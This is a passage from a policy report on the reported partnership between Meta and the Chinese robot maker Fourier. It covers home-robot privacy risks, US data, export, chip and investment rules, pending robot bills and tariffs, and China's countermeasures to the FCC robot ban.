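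US agencies can also compel companies such as Meta to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A court approves the procedures each year, and companies can challenge the orders. Fourier lacks these protections, but a European family could reasonably worry about both governments.

### Meta as the holder of home data

PCWPlus wrote in a headline that Zuckerberg building humanoids with the Chinese is not a reassuring thought. Part of that worry is about Meta, which would have the easiest access of anyone because it would probably run the owner's account, the cloud service and the AI.

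Meta could use recordings to train its models or target advertising, and its staff or contractors could see private scenes. A home robot would also record guests, children and cleaners who never accepted Meta's terms. An ordinary mistake, such as a faulty update or an AI model's error about where a child is standing, could cause physical harm.

Meta's smart glasses are the closest precedent. In April 2025 Meta changed the privacy policy for its Ray-Ban glasses, removing the option to stop the company from storing voice recordings. Meta can keep the recordings for up to a year, though users can still delete them. The glasses' AI camera features also stay on unless the wearer turns off the "Hey Meta" voice command. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contract workers in Kenya who labelled footage from the glasses had seen people undressed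 and other intimate scenes. Wearers can take the glasses off before going into the bathroom, but a robot has to see the bathroom to clean it.

Meta has also settled two lawsuits over face recognition, a class action in Illinois for $650 million and a suit by the state of Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024. Both concerned its use of faces in Facebook photos without proper consent. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, but a household robot would have an obvious use for a similar one because it needs to identify who is giving it orders.

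The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has put Meta under two privacy orders. The first, in 2012, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about how private their information was. The FTC later accused the company of breaking that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter one. The second order took effect in 2020, lasts 20 years and requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch, submit to independent assessments and get users' express consent for new uses of face recognition. In 2023 the FTC proposed further limits and said the independent assessor had found gaps in Meta's privacy programme. Meta disputed the agency's case.

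The 2020 order would probably apply to a home robot, but it mostly regulates how Meta makes decisions and doesn't require the company to keep video inside the home. Stronger safeguards would be processing on the robot by default, a separate choice about whether recordings can train AI, a visible recording light and a shutter that covers the cameras. The FCC's ban doesn't require any of these, but Meta could adopt them all no matter who builds the robot.

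## US limits on sharing data, chips and software with a Chinese partner

The FCC's ban matters mainly when a company wants to bring a robot to market. Other US rules can apply during research because they limit what an American company may give a Chinese one, including personal data, know-how, chips and money. No outlet has reported that Meta broke any of these rules.

Whether US limits on sharing data, chips and software apply depends mostly on terms that Meta and Fourier have kept private. Gu Jie, Fourier's founder and chief executive, declined to comment for now when the Chinese business outlet Yicai asked about the project, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026).

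### The Justice Department's data rule

The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes it as "effectively export controls" on Americans' data. The rule has no exception for consent, so a family could not make a transfer lawful by agreeing to it.

The rule applies when an American person or company makes a deal that gives a "country of concern" or a "covered person" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, as CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a university's compliance page, lists them. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which contains the full rule, defines covered persons as:

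- companies organized in a country of concern, or with their main place of business there
- foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by covered persons or countries of concern
- foreign people who work for such companies as employees or contractors
- foreign people who live mainly in a country of concern
- anyone the Attorney General designates

Fourier is a covered person because it is a Shanghai company, whoever its shareholders are. Its engineers in Shanghai are covered too.

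The same is true of most people Meta might hire in China, such as local engineers for the jobs it advertised in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Meta therefore couldn't avoid the rule by giving recordings to its own Chinese staff instead of Fourier's. The rule exempts some transfers within a corporate group for supporting business such as payroll, but that exemption probably wouldn't cover engineering work on robot recordings.

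The rule covers six kinds of personal data and sets a volume threshold for each. Data below the threshold are not "bulk", and the rule usually doesn't apply to them.

| Data | Bulk if it covers more than | How a home robot might collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data; other data on a person's molecular biology | 100 people; 1,000 people | It wouldn't |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Recognizing people by face, voice or walk |
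| Precise location (within 1,000 metres) | 1,000 devices | Satellite positioning |
| Health data | 10,000 people | Helping someone take medicine |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | Ordering groceries |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people | Owners' accounts |

If a data set mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Only data about "US persons" (American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone in the United States) count toward it. Recordings of Fourier's staff in Shanghai would not add to the total.

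The total covers the preceding 12 months. ReadRegs' *Title 28 · DOJ*, a copy of the regulation, shows that the total includes every covered deal between the same American company and the same covered person, so splitting one large transfer into several small ones doesn't lower it. Anonymizing or encrypting the data doesn't lower it either.

"Access" includes the ability to view data, even if nobody uses it. A maintenance account that could open recordings would count.

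A separate category, government-related data, has no volume threshold. It includes precise location data from certain sensitive government sites, so the rules could cover even one robot's location record from a listed military base.

### Prohibited and restricted deals

The rule prohibits data brokerage with covered persons. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal when the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. The rule also prohibits deals that give covered persons access to bulk human genomic and similar data.

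Vendor, employment and investment agreements are restricted, which means an American company can enter into one only if it meets security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. These include access controls, logs and measures such as masking or encryption, which together must keep covered persons from seeing the data in identifiable form. The company must also have a compliance programme, undergo an annual audit and keep records for ten years.

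The category of a deal with Fourier would depend on why Fourier received the data. If Meta paid Fourier to fix the robot's balance and Fourier's engineers needed recordings for the job, the deal would be a vendor agreement. If Meta let Fourier train its own robots on the recordings, perhaps in return for a lower price, the deal would look much more like data brokerage.

The Justice Department can license a deal that the rule would otherwise block. The *Data Security Program cheat sheet* gives the maximum civil penalty as $368,136 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

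### Two illustrative cases

In the first of two invented cases, Meta tests a robot in an American laboratory with 40 employees. The robot learns to recognize each employee by face and voice, and Fourier's engineers can see all the data. The data are sensitive and a covered person has access to them, but 40 people is far below the threshold of 1,000. The rule would not apply unless the test also involved government-related data.

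In the second, Meta places robots in 1,200 American homes, and Fourier's engineers can see the faces and hear the voices that the robots record. Even one person per home would be enough people for the data to count as bulk, but the recordings may not count as biometric identifiers. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines these as characteristics "used to recognize or verify the identity of an individual", such as facial images, voice prints and gait, "that are enrolled in a biometric system". On a natural reading, a video that happens to show someone's face doesn't count unless the system uses the face to identify that person.

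The result therefore depends heavily on how the robot works and what it sends.

| What Fourier can see within 12 months | Count | Bulk? |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and voices of 40 enrolled employees | 40 people | No |
| The same test with 26 different groups of 40 | 1,040 people | Yes |
| 1,200 homes, one enrolled person in each | 1,200 people | Yes |
| 450 of those homes, two enrolled people in each | 900 people | No |
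| 1,200 homes, no recognition, but precise robot locations | 1,200 devices | Yes |
| 1,200 homes, ordinary video with no recognition or location | None | Probably not |

The last row shows a considerable gap, because video of a bedroom and a map of the house are not in themselves among the six kinds of data, though they can be more intimate than a face template. Meta would struggle to rely on this gap, because a household robot would probably need face or voice recognition.

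If the robots recognized people and Fourier was working for Meta as a vendor, the home trial would be a restricted deal. Meta could not run it as described, because Fourier's engineers would see identifiable faces. Meta could blur the faces and alter the voices before sharing anything, or give Fourier only the joint and motor data, which is most of what an engineer needs to fix a walking problem. It could also let Fourier see recordings from fewer homes, as in the fourth row. However, if Fourier could use the recordings for its own products, the deal might be prohibited, and masking would not be enough.

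Whether the rule applies depends on how many Americans' data Fourier can access and whether the robot identifies them. Neither has been disclosed. No outlet has reported a trial in people's homes, so the first case is probably closer to the present situation.

### When sharing know-how counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Sharing such information in a conversation can therefore be an export.

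| Situation | How the regulations treat it |
|---|---|
| A Meta engineer emails a design from California to Shanghai | An export to China |
| The engineer flies to Shanghai with the design on a laptop | An export, even if nobody at Fourier sees the file |
| The engineer explains an American design to Fourier's staff in the factory | A release of technology in China |
| A Chinese engineer from Fourier visits California and reads Meta's source code | A "deemed export" to China, although the code never leaves the United States |
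| The same visitor sees the finished program run but not its source code | Usually not a deemed export, unless the demonstration reveals controlled know-how |
| Fourier's staff show a Meta engineer a design they developed in China | Usually not a US export; Chinese rules may apply |

Deemed export rules apply according to the visitor's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese citizen with an American green card is exempt, wherever they work. Under the data rule, by contrast, anyone in the United States, including a visitor, counts as a US person.

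Most exports don't need a licence. The exporter has to check whether the item is on the Commerce Control List and, if it is, whether its entry requires a licence for China. The list's main entry for robots covers machines built for unusual conditions, such as handling explosives, withstanding very high radiation or working above 30,000 metres. A robot for loading dishwashers does not fit that description. Ordinary commercial technology with no entry falls into a residual category, EAR99, and can usually go to China without a licence.

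Certain thermal cameras, precision gyroscopes and encryption products that a humanoid might contain have their own entries on the control list, and the know-how behind them may need a licence even if the robot itself doesn't. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for something the list doesn't normally control. An American company may need a licence even for fairly ordinary technology if it knows the item is for a military user in China.

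Li-Chen Miller's reported stay of nearly two months at Fourier's factory was therefore not in itself an export. The information the Meta team brought with it is more important. If Fourier contributed most of the body, much of the mechanical know-how probably moved from Fourier to Meta. The US rules would matter more for anything Meta contributed, such as sensor designs or hand-control software. Neither company has disclosed what it shared, so outsiders cannot classify it.

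### Published software and open model weights

US export regulations generally don't cover published information and software, meaning material that the public can get and pass on without restriction, for example from a journal, an open conference or a website. Fourier can therefore use most open-source robotics code as freely as an American company can. Encryption software is a partial exception, because publishing it sometimes requires notifying the US government.

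The same principle covers open model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A Chinese company that downloads an open model is in much the same position as a reader of a published paper. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not weights that were already public. In May 2025 the department said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

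This treatment covers only published material. If Meta trained an open model further on its own robot data and sent the new weights privately to Fourier, those weights would be unpublished. So would private training code, or an engineer's advice on making the model work on Max. All of these could be subject to the regulations, though they might not need a licence.

Meta may have no reason to share model weights. Max reportedly has a separate platform for motion control, so Fourier could work on walking and balance while the robot sent requests to an AI model on Meta's servers. Using a model remotely generally does not count as exporting its weights. The key fact is whether Meta has given Fourier any unpublished code or weights, and that is not public.

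### Nvidia's Jetson Thor

Max, the robot that the companies reportedly built in Shanghai, has an American-designed Nvidia chip as its computer. This almost certainly doesn't conflict with US limits on selling AI chips to China, because those limits are aimed at much more powerful chips for data centres.

The distributor Arrow's product page, *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, classifies the kit as 5A992.c for export and lists China among the regions it is intended for. Arrow's *NVIDIA Jetson T5000* gives the same code for the module that a manufacturer would put into a robot. The code covers mass-market products that contain encryption. The US government controls them mainly to keep them from countries it accuses of supporting terrorism, so a sale to an ordinary Chinese company normally needs no licence. Chips in the 5A992 category that exceed the AI limits are classified as 5A992.z instead.

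Arrow's listing is good evidence but not an official ruling. NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* page warns that its classifications are informational and can change, and that users are responsible for complying with the law. But a reply to christopher.wallwork in *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, points customers to distributors' pages for these codes and gives 5A992.c for an older Jetson module. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) lists a different code, 4A994.L, for the version of Thor used in cars, which is also a low level of control.

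The chip's performance supports the classification. BIS measures AI chips by "total processing performance", the number of operations per second in trillions multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Arrow advertises 2,070 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. This includes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the headline figure, and the official measure leaves it out:

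2,070 ÷ 2 = 1,035

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

Thor reaches about 86% of the main threshold, which is 4,800. Lower thresholds apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. According to Compute Law Blog, Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are all well above 4,800 and need a licence for export to China. BIS loosened its policy somewhat in January 2026, when it began to consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000, including the H200, if they also stay under a limit on memory speed.

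Chinese robot makers can therefore generally buy Jetson Thor, and the main exceptions depend on the buyer. The reseller Waveshare's product page, *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, bars sales to several countries but not China. It also bars sales for military use or to anyone on the Entity List, a US list of organizations that need a licence to receive American products. Unitree is on the Pentagon's separate list of companies with alleged military ties, which does not by itself stop it from buying these chips, though a cautious seller would ask more questions. No outlet reports that Fourier is on either list. Whether a sale is allowed could also depend on who receives the chips and whether Fourier has military customers, but neither has been disclosed.

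The government may also change the rules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that officials were considering tighter controls on Jetson processors but had not decided which models to include. The article mentions the Nano and Orin but not Thor. It is short and names no source, so it is weak evidence that new controls are coming. Nvidia said the same day that it would tighten its own export safeguards, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026), but that announcement followed a dispute over its advanced chips.

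If officials restricted Orin, they would have little reason to leave out Thor, which Arrow describes as up to 7.5 times as powerful. Meta could then need a licence to put Thor into robots at Fourier's factory. Meta could instead install the computers in another country, but the engineers in Shanghai would have trouble testing a robot without its main computer. Switching to a Chinese chip would mean revising and retesting the software, and performance might be lower.

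### Buying a stake or forming a joint venture

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, 31 CFR Part 850, have applied since 2 January 2025. They cover American investments in Chinese companies that work on certain kinds of semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Meta could pay Fourier for robots or engineering without triggering the rules, but they could apply if it bought shares, made a loan that could convert into shares or formed a joint venture.

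Under these rules, an American investor must notify the Treasury if the Chinese company develops an AI system of any size that it intends for "the control of robotic systems". The notice is due within 30 days of completing the deal. Fourier very probably develops such software for its own humanoids, so a stake in the company would probably require a notice.

The Treasury prohibits the investment if the Chinese company develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or trains a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That amount is typical of a large general-purpose language model and far more than a robot needs to learn to walk. The rules contain some exceptions. Congress wrote a version of the programme into law in December 2025, so the details may change as the Treasury issues new regulations.

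A joint venture could fall under the rules even if it were headquartered outside China. Meta might also have to notify the Treasury if it set up its own Chinese subsidiary to develop robot-control AI, though the jobs it has advertised in China don't suggest that it plans to.

No outlet has reported that Meta holds a stake in Fourier or has formed a joint venture with it. The deciding fact is whether the contract gives Meta any ownership or a right to acquire it later.

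### Computing power

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips through data centres in other countries (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The rule would affect this partnership only if Meta gave Fourier access to such computing power, and no outlet has reported that Meta does.

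## Reactions in Washington, pending bills and trade measures

A general news search on 6 December 2026 found no comment from any US official on Meta's work with Fourier, though it may have missed a lawmaker's letter or a remark at a hearing that got little coverage. The story broke three days before the midterm elections, when many members of Congress were campaigning.

Lawmakers said a lot about Chinese robots earlier in 2026, before the Max project became public on 31 October, but they singled out Unitree. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in 2025 every member of the House Select Committee on China asked the administration to add Unitree to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the Commerce Department's Entity List and the FCC's Covered List. The Pentagon has since added the company to its list.

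### The GUARD Act

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee, introduced the Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act on 3 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, co-sponsored it. Under the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), the process would run as follows:

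1. A national security agency has one year to decide whether humanoid and four-legged robots from companies with certain foreign ties pose an unacceptable risk.
2. If it finds such a risk, the FCC must put the robots on the Covered List within 30 days.
3. If it finds none, it reports to Congress within 30 days, and the other national security agencies have 180 days to review the finding.
4. If no agency decides within the year, the FCC must list all the robots.

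Delay would therefore produce a ban. Congress used the same device against the drone makers DJI and Autel.

The FCC's own ban came less than two months after Moolenaar introduced the bill and already covers new Chinese humanoids. The bill would still extend the restrictions, because the FCC ban depends on where a robot is made and what its parts cost, while the bill depends on who makes the robot and who their partners are. It covers companies based in China or another country of concern, their affiliates and subsidiaries, and any company that has a joint venture, technology-sharing agreement or licensing agreement with one of them.

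That last group could include Meta. Nobody outside the two companies has seen the contract, but it would be surprising if they developed a robot together without sharing technology.

| Robot | FCC ban | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier builds it in Shanghai | Barred without an exemption | Covered |
| A Japanese company with no Chinese partner builds it in Japan | Barred without an exemption | Not covered, but the FCC ban would remain |
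| Meta builds it in the US under licence from Fourier, with over 65% American parts by cost | Allowed | Probably covered |
| An American company with no Chinese partner builds it in the US, with over 65% American parts by cost | Allowed | Not covered |

"Covered" means that an agency would have to review the robot and might clear it. The third row matters most for Meta because licensing Fourier's design and building the robot in the United States is otherwise its most promising way into the American market.

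The bill ends with a rule that nothing in it applies to "any country that is not a country of concern". This rule more likely protects allied countries from being treated like China than exempts every American company. Meta's lawyers could argue that it exempts Meta because the United States is not a country of concern, but that reading would leave the provisions on joint ventures and licences with much less effect, since a partner based in China is covered anyway.

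Unlike the FCC ban, the bill also covers software designed to control a humanoid. If Fourier wrote the motion-control code for an American-made robot, the code itself could be added to the Covered List.

The bill would not stop Meta from using a robot for its own research or remove existing robots, and prototypes could still enter under the import exception for development and testing. Moolenaar describes the effect more strongly in the House Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots* (2026), where he says the Act would "ban Chinese robots from our nation's homes, factories, and fields".

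### The July hearing

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's communications and technology subcommittee held a hearing on 22 July 2026 on this bill and others, including some on broadband and robocalls. The market was still open when the witnesses argued for restrictions, as the FCC did not act until six days later.

Michael Robbins, who runs the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), made the main case for the bill. AUVSI is a trade group for drones and robotics, and some of its members would gain from having fewer Chinese competitors. In written testimony, Robbins (2026) argued that a technology becomes harder to restrict as more units come into use. By the time the government restricted Chinese drones, one manufacturer accounted for 96% of the drones detected in American airspace. By the same reasoning, humanoids would be easier to restrict now, while they are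 still rare.

This is a good argument for acting early, and it still applies after the FCC ban. Chinese companies can keep selling models that the FCC authorized before 28 July, so the number in use can still grow. But the GUARD Act relies on the same list and wouldn't stop those sales either.

Robbins also told the panel that a hacked laptop can only expose data, while a hacked robot can also move around a factory or hospital and do physical damage. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) quotes his claim that connected robots "are known to be directing data directly back to the PRC" and are mapping, surveilling and collecting audio. The research on Unitree's G1 supports only part of his claim, because the robot sent status reports to China but the researchers could not confirm that it sent audio or maps.

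Lindsay Gorman, a former White House technology adviser, spoke more about AI than robots. She warned that AI is making cyberattacks easier, and wanted the United States to offer other countries cheaper alternatives to Chinese AI models. That suggests a weakness in relying only on bans, since a ban at home doesn't make American products competitive abroad. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the full committee, presented the bill as a continuation of earlier action against Chinese telecoms equipment and drones. IANS quotes nobody who opposed the bill.

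PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*, a bill tracker's page, lists the bill as still in committee.

### The House defence bill

On the day of the hearing, the full House passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy, by 216 votes to 212. Section 163 would stop the Pentagon from buying or leasing certain humanoid robots. The section probably began as an amendment by Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, since the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #1* (2026) lists his proposal, "Prohibition on Chinese Humanoid Robotic Systems".

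According to the June committee text reproduced by Bill Sponsor, the Pentagon could not obtain a humanoid if a company from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea:

- produced or developed it
- provided its firmware, other software, AI models, remote updates or cloud services
- controlled remote access to it, or its maintenance, data transmission or updates.

Any one of these is enough, so a robot that Meta built in Ohio from American parts would fail if Fourier had written its motion software. Off-the-shelf parts are acceptable if they were not designed specifically for humanoids and don't give a foreign adversary access or control. A standard Chinese bearing would pass, but it is less clear whether an actuator that Fourier designed for a humanoid would.

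Section 163 would also address a gap in the FCC ban, which doesn't affect sales to federal agencies. It would not apply to a robot that Meta used privately. The Pentagon could waive the rule for research or security testing if it kept the robot isolated and off its operational networks. The section's heading includes "use" as well as procurement, but the prohibition in the June text covers only obtaining robots under contracts signed after the bill becomes law.

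Accounts of the House bill disagree about whether it contains the GUARD Act:

- The House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) announces that the bill includes the Act's requirement for the Pentagon to start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide.
- Richard Chen, in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, a South China Morning Post article, reports that the bill leaves out the Act's most sweeping measures and does not touch commercial sales.
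- Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's note, applies the name GUARD Act to the Pentagon purchasing ban. It also expands the acronym differently, as the "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act", so it may be describing another bill.

The House bill most likely has two separate provisions. Section 163 is the purchasing ban, and its wording has little in common with Moolenaar's bill. Moolenaar also filed his own text in June, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House may have adopted the review and left out the automatic listing, which would fit his statement that the bill includes "part of" the Act. A review alone could still matter, because existing law requires the FCC to list equipment once a national security agency finds that it poses an unacceptable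 risk.

Moolenaar's June amendment also defined robots more broadly than the original bill, which covers machines that move on two or four limbs. The amendment covers any machine with at least one limb, or with limbs and wheels. A humanoid torso on a wheeled base would fall only under the amendment. Max almost certainly falls under both, since it appears to walk.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defense authorization bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still compared the House bill with that committee text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. Both chambers must agree on one text, and House provisions often disappear at that stage.

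The negotiations were still going on in early December. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering stricter controls on AI chips as part of the bill. In the opinion column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) had argued against adding them. That dispute is about chips, but a push for a bill with fewer additions could also lead lawmakers to drop the robot provisions.

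### Other bills on government purchases

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, announced the American Security Robotics Act in March 2026. It would stop the federal government from buying or using ground robots made by foreign adversaries and bar the use of federal funds in connection with them. The senators' stated reasons, according to Virginia Business, were that the robots could collect data for China and that someone could control them remotely.

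A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, notes that the bill covers not only humanoids but also wheeled and tracked machines, whose main users are police and emergency services. Agencies could still use covered robots for counterterrorism or counterintelligence if they modified them to prevent data from being sent to the manufacturer. FDD considers the bill milder than other recent measures against Chinese robots.

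Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced an older bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act, in November 2025. It would bar federal agencies from buying any humanoid that a covered foreign company had designed, tested, developed or manufactured, so Fourier's design work alone would be enough to exclude a robot. According to PolicyRisk's *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025*, the ban would start 180 days after enactment, the Pentagon could waive it for national security or research, and the bill would widen government screening of foreign investment in humanoid technology. A Chinese company buying into an American robot maker would then face closer review.

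This bill could affect private research because its text, published by the U.S. Congress, also restricts the use of these humanoids by anyone awarded a federal contract. It could stop Meta from using Max in its own laboratory if Meta held such a contract and the restriction applied to everything a contractor does, rather than only to its work for the government.

House members filed similar proposals as amendments to the defence bill in June. One by Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, would give the Pentagon a year to stop signing contracts for certain robots and two years to stop operating them in sensitive settings. The filing does not show whether the House adopted it.

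| Measure | What it would add to the FCC ban | Would it affect a robot Meta uses for its own research? |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Robots from partners of Chinese companies; control software | Not its use; imports would still need an exception |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Pentagon purchases and leases | No |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchases and use; federal funding | Only if federal money were involved |
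| Humanoid ROBOT Act | Federal purchases; use by contractors; investment screening | Possibly, if Meta had a federal contract |

### What survives the end of this Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. The GUARD Act and the two Senate purchasing bills will almost certainly expire unless negotiators put their contents into the defence bill. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the bills would have to start over with new numbers and new committee votes.

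The defence bill is much more likely to pass because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, often in December. If negotiators keep Section 163, it becomes permanent law. If they drop it, the Pentagon can still choose not to buy Chinese humanoids.

The FCC ban, the Justice Department's data rule and the export controls rest on laws already in force, so they will continue into 2027 whether or not any of these bills pass. But the executive branch can change its own rules fairly easily. A future administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could take humanoids off the Covered List, and a law requiring the ban would make that harder.

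### The Section 232 investigation

Tariffs could affect the partnership even if Congress passes nothing. On 2 September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating imported robots, industrial machinery and their parts under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. This law lets the president restrict imports, usually with tariffs, if the department finds that the imports threaten national security.

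The Commerce Department had 270 days to report, until 30 May 2026. The president then has up to 90 days to decide, so a decision was due by late August. It may not have been made by then, because administrations have missed Section 232 deadlines before and have sometimes left the reports unpublished for years. Importers of humanoids or their parts would need to check the current tariff schedule.

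The tariff investigation includes parts, so a tariff could make Chinese actuators more expensive, even though they can enter the United States freely under the FCC ban. A tariff could also apply to a prototype that Meta imported only for research, unless the president made an exception.

Less obviously, a tariff could make it harder for an American-made robot to avoid the FCC ban. Procurement rules count import duty as part of the cost of a foreign component. Take a robot with $50,000 of parts, of which $33,000 are American and $17,000 foreign. Its domestic share is 66%, just above the required 65%. With a hypothetical 25% tariff, the foreign parts would cost $21,250:

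33,000 ÷ (33,000 + 21,250) = 61%

The robot would now count as foreign-produced, although nothing in it had changed. Its manufacturer would have to replace more foreign parts or apply for an exemption. Over time a tariff might lead companies to make those parts in the United States, but a small manufacturer could lose access to the market first.

### The dispute over wider restrictions

Supporters of wider restrictions can point to gaps in the FCC ban, especially on software and government purchases. The purchasing bills are the easiest to defend, because an agency has good reason to keep a networked Chinese robot out of a military base and buying a different one costs the public relatively little. The GUARD Act's software provision also addresses a more plausible route for spying or sabotage than where a robot is made.

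The harm to American research is harder to dismiss. Robbins himself told the July hearing that research institutions have increasingly turned to cheap Chinese robots, which he attributed to subsidies. A university could buy three Unitree G1s for less than the $100,000 that one American humanoid might cost. The American Security Robotics Act could keep laboratories that depend on federal grants from buying the Chinese robots, which would leave students with fewer robots to work with, at least until American companies sold something comparable.

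Security researchers also need access to Chinese robots to find flaws in them. Section 163 has a waiver for this kind of work, but only for the Pentagon. The GUARD Act has no research exemption, so independent researchers would depend on older models and the FCC's import exceptions.

The GUARD Act's treatment of partners is its most disruptive provision for companies. If Nvidia's work with Unitree involves a technology-sharing agreement, for example, the Act could bring Nvidia's robot software under review, even when customers use it in American robots. Companies might drop harmless joint projects to avoid that risk. Congress could limit this effect by applying the Act only to robots that contain a Chinese partner's design or code, which would still include a Meta robot based on Fourier's work.

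Wider restrictions could also repeat the abrupt drone cut-off that Kyle Chan of Brookings criticized. None of the four bills would pay for new factories. American companies that gave up their Chinese partners would still need Chinese materials, because China controls roughly 89% of the critical minerals used in advanced robots, according to The Washington Times.

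## China's reaction and the controls it holds

Chinese officials condemned the US robot ban within a day and announced countermeasures after eight days, but none of them targets robots. State media later presented Meta's reported work with Fourier as a good example of cooperation. Beijing has the legal means to slow or stop such work, and in April 2026 it used one of them to block another Meta deal.

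### The response to the robot ban

China's foreign ministry responded first. On 29 July 2026 its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that protectionism "does not make the U.S. more competitive", according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The ministry also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

The commerce ministry went further the next day, demanding that the United States withdraw the ban and threatening countermeasures if it refused. According to *商务部回应美将外国电力逆变器和先进机器人设备列入“覆盖清单”* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson argued that Washington presents the measure as non-discriminatory but in practice discriminates against Chinese companies. This is partly right, because although the ban applies to every foreign country, Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids and have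 the least chance of an exemption. The spokesperson also complained that Washington was interfering in normal business between companies. Max, which was still secret, would have been a good example.

Vice Premier He Lifeng raised the new restrictions the same day in a video call with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. A day later, the People's Daily commentary *Washington's robot ban misses the bigger picture* (2026) argued that the ban will fail because Chinese robot makers can sell elsewhere, particularly in developing countries. It cites DJI's continued dominance of the drone market despite American restrictions. But its market figures come from a 2025 report, so they almost certainly predate the FCC's late December 2025 ban on new foreign drones and can't show that ban's effects.

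Robot makers were more cautious. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reported on 3 August that Chinese companies were still assessing the effects.

### The countermeasures of 5 August

Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) lists what Beijing did next.

| Measure | Who it affects |
|---|---|
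| Strict case-by-case review of exports to the US of drones, key parts and related technology on China's export control list | American buyers of Chinese drones and parts |
| National security investigation into imported printers and copiers that use foreign system software | Foreign makers of office equipment |
| Countermeasures against Compliance Testing LLC | A US testing company accused of helping the FCC |
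| Countermeasures against six other US entities | Organizations accused of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang |
| Suspension of follow-up factory inspections by US certification bodies | US companies that inspect factories for China's compulsory product certification |

These measures responded to more than the robot ban. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also complained about FCC action on telecoms, testing laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables. The ministry was particularly angry that the Department of Homeland Security had added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced labour list on 31 July, the day after He's call.

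The ministry called its response "generally restrained" and warned of further measures if Washington added restrictions. The description is accurate for robots, since Beijing did not restrict exports of humanoid parts. American robot makers depend on those parts, and the drone measure would have been an obvious model for restricting them. One likely reason is that Chinese suppliers want to keep their American customers.

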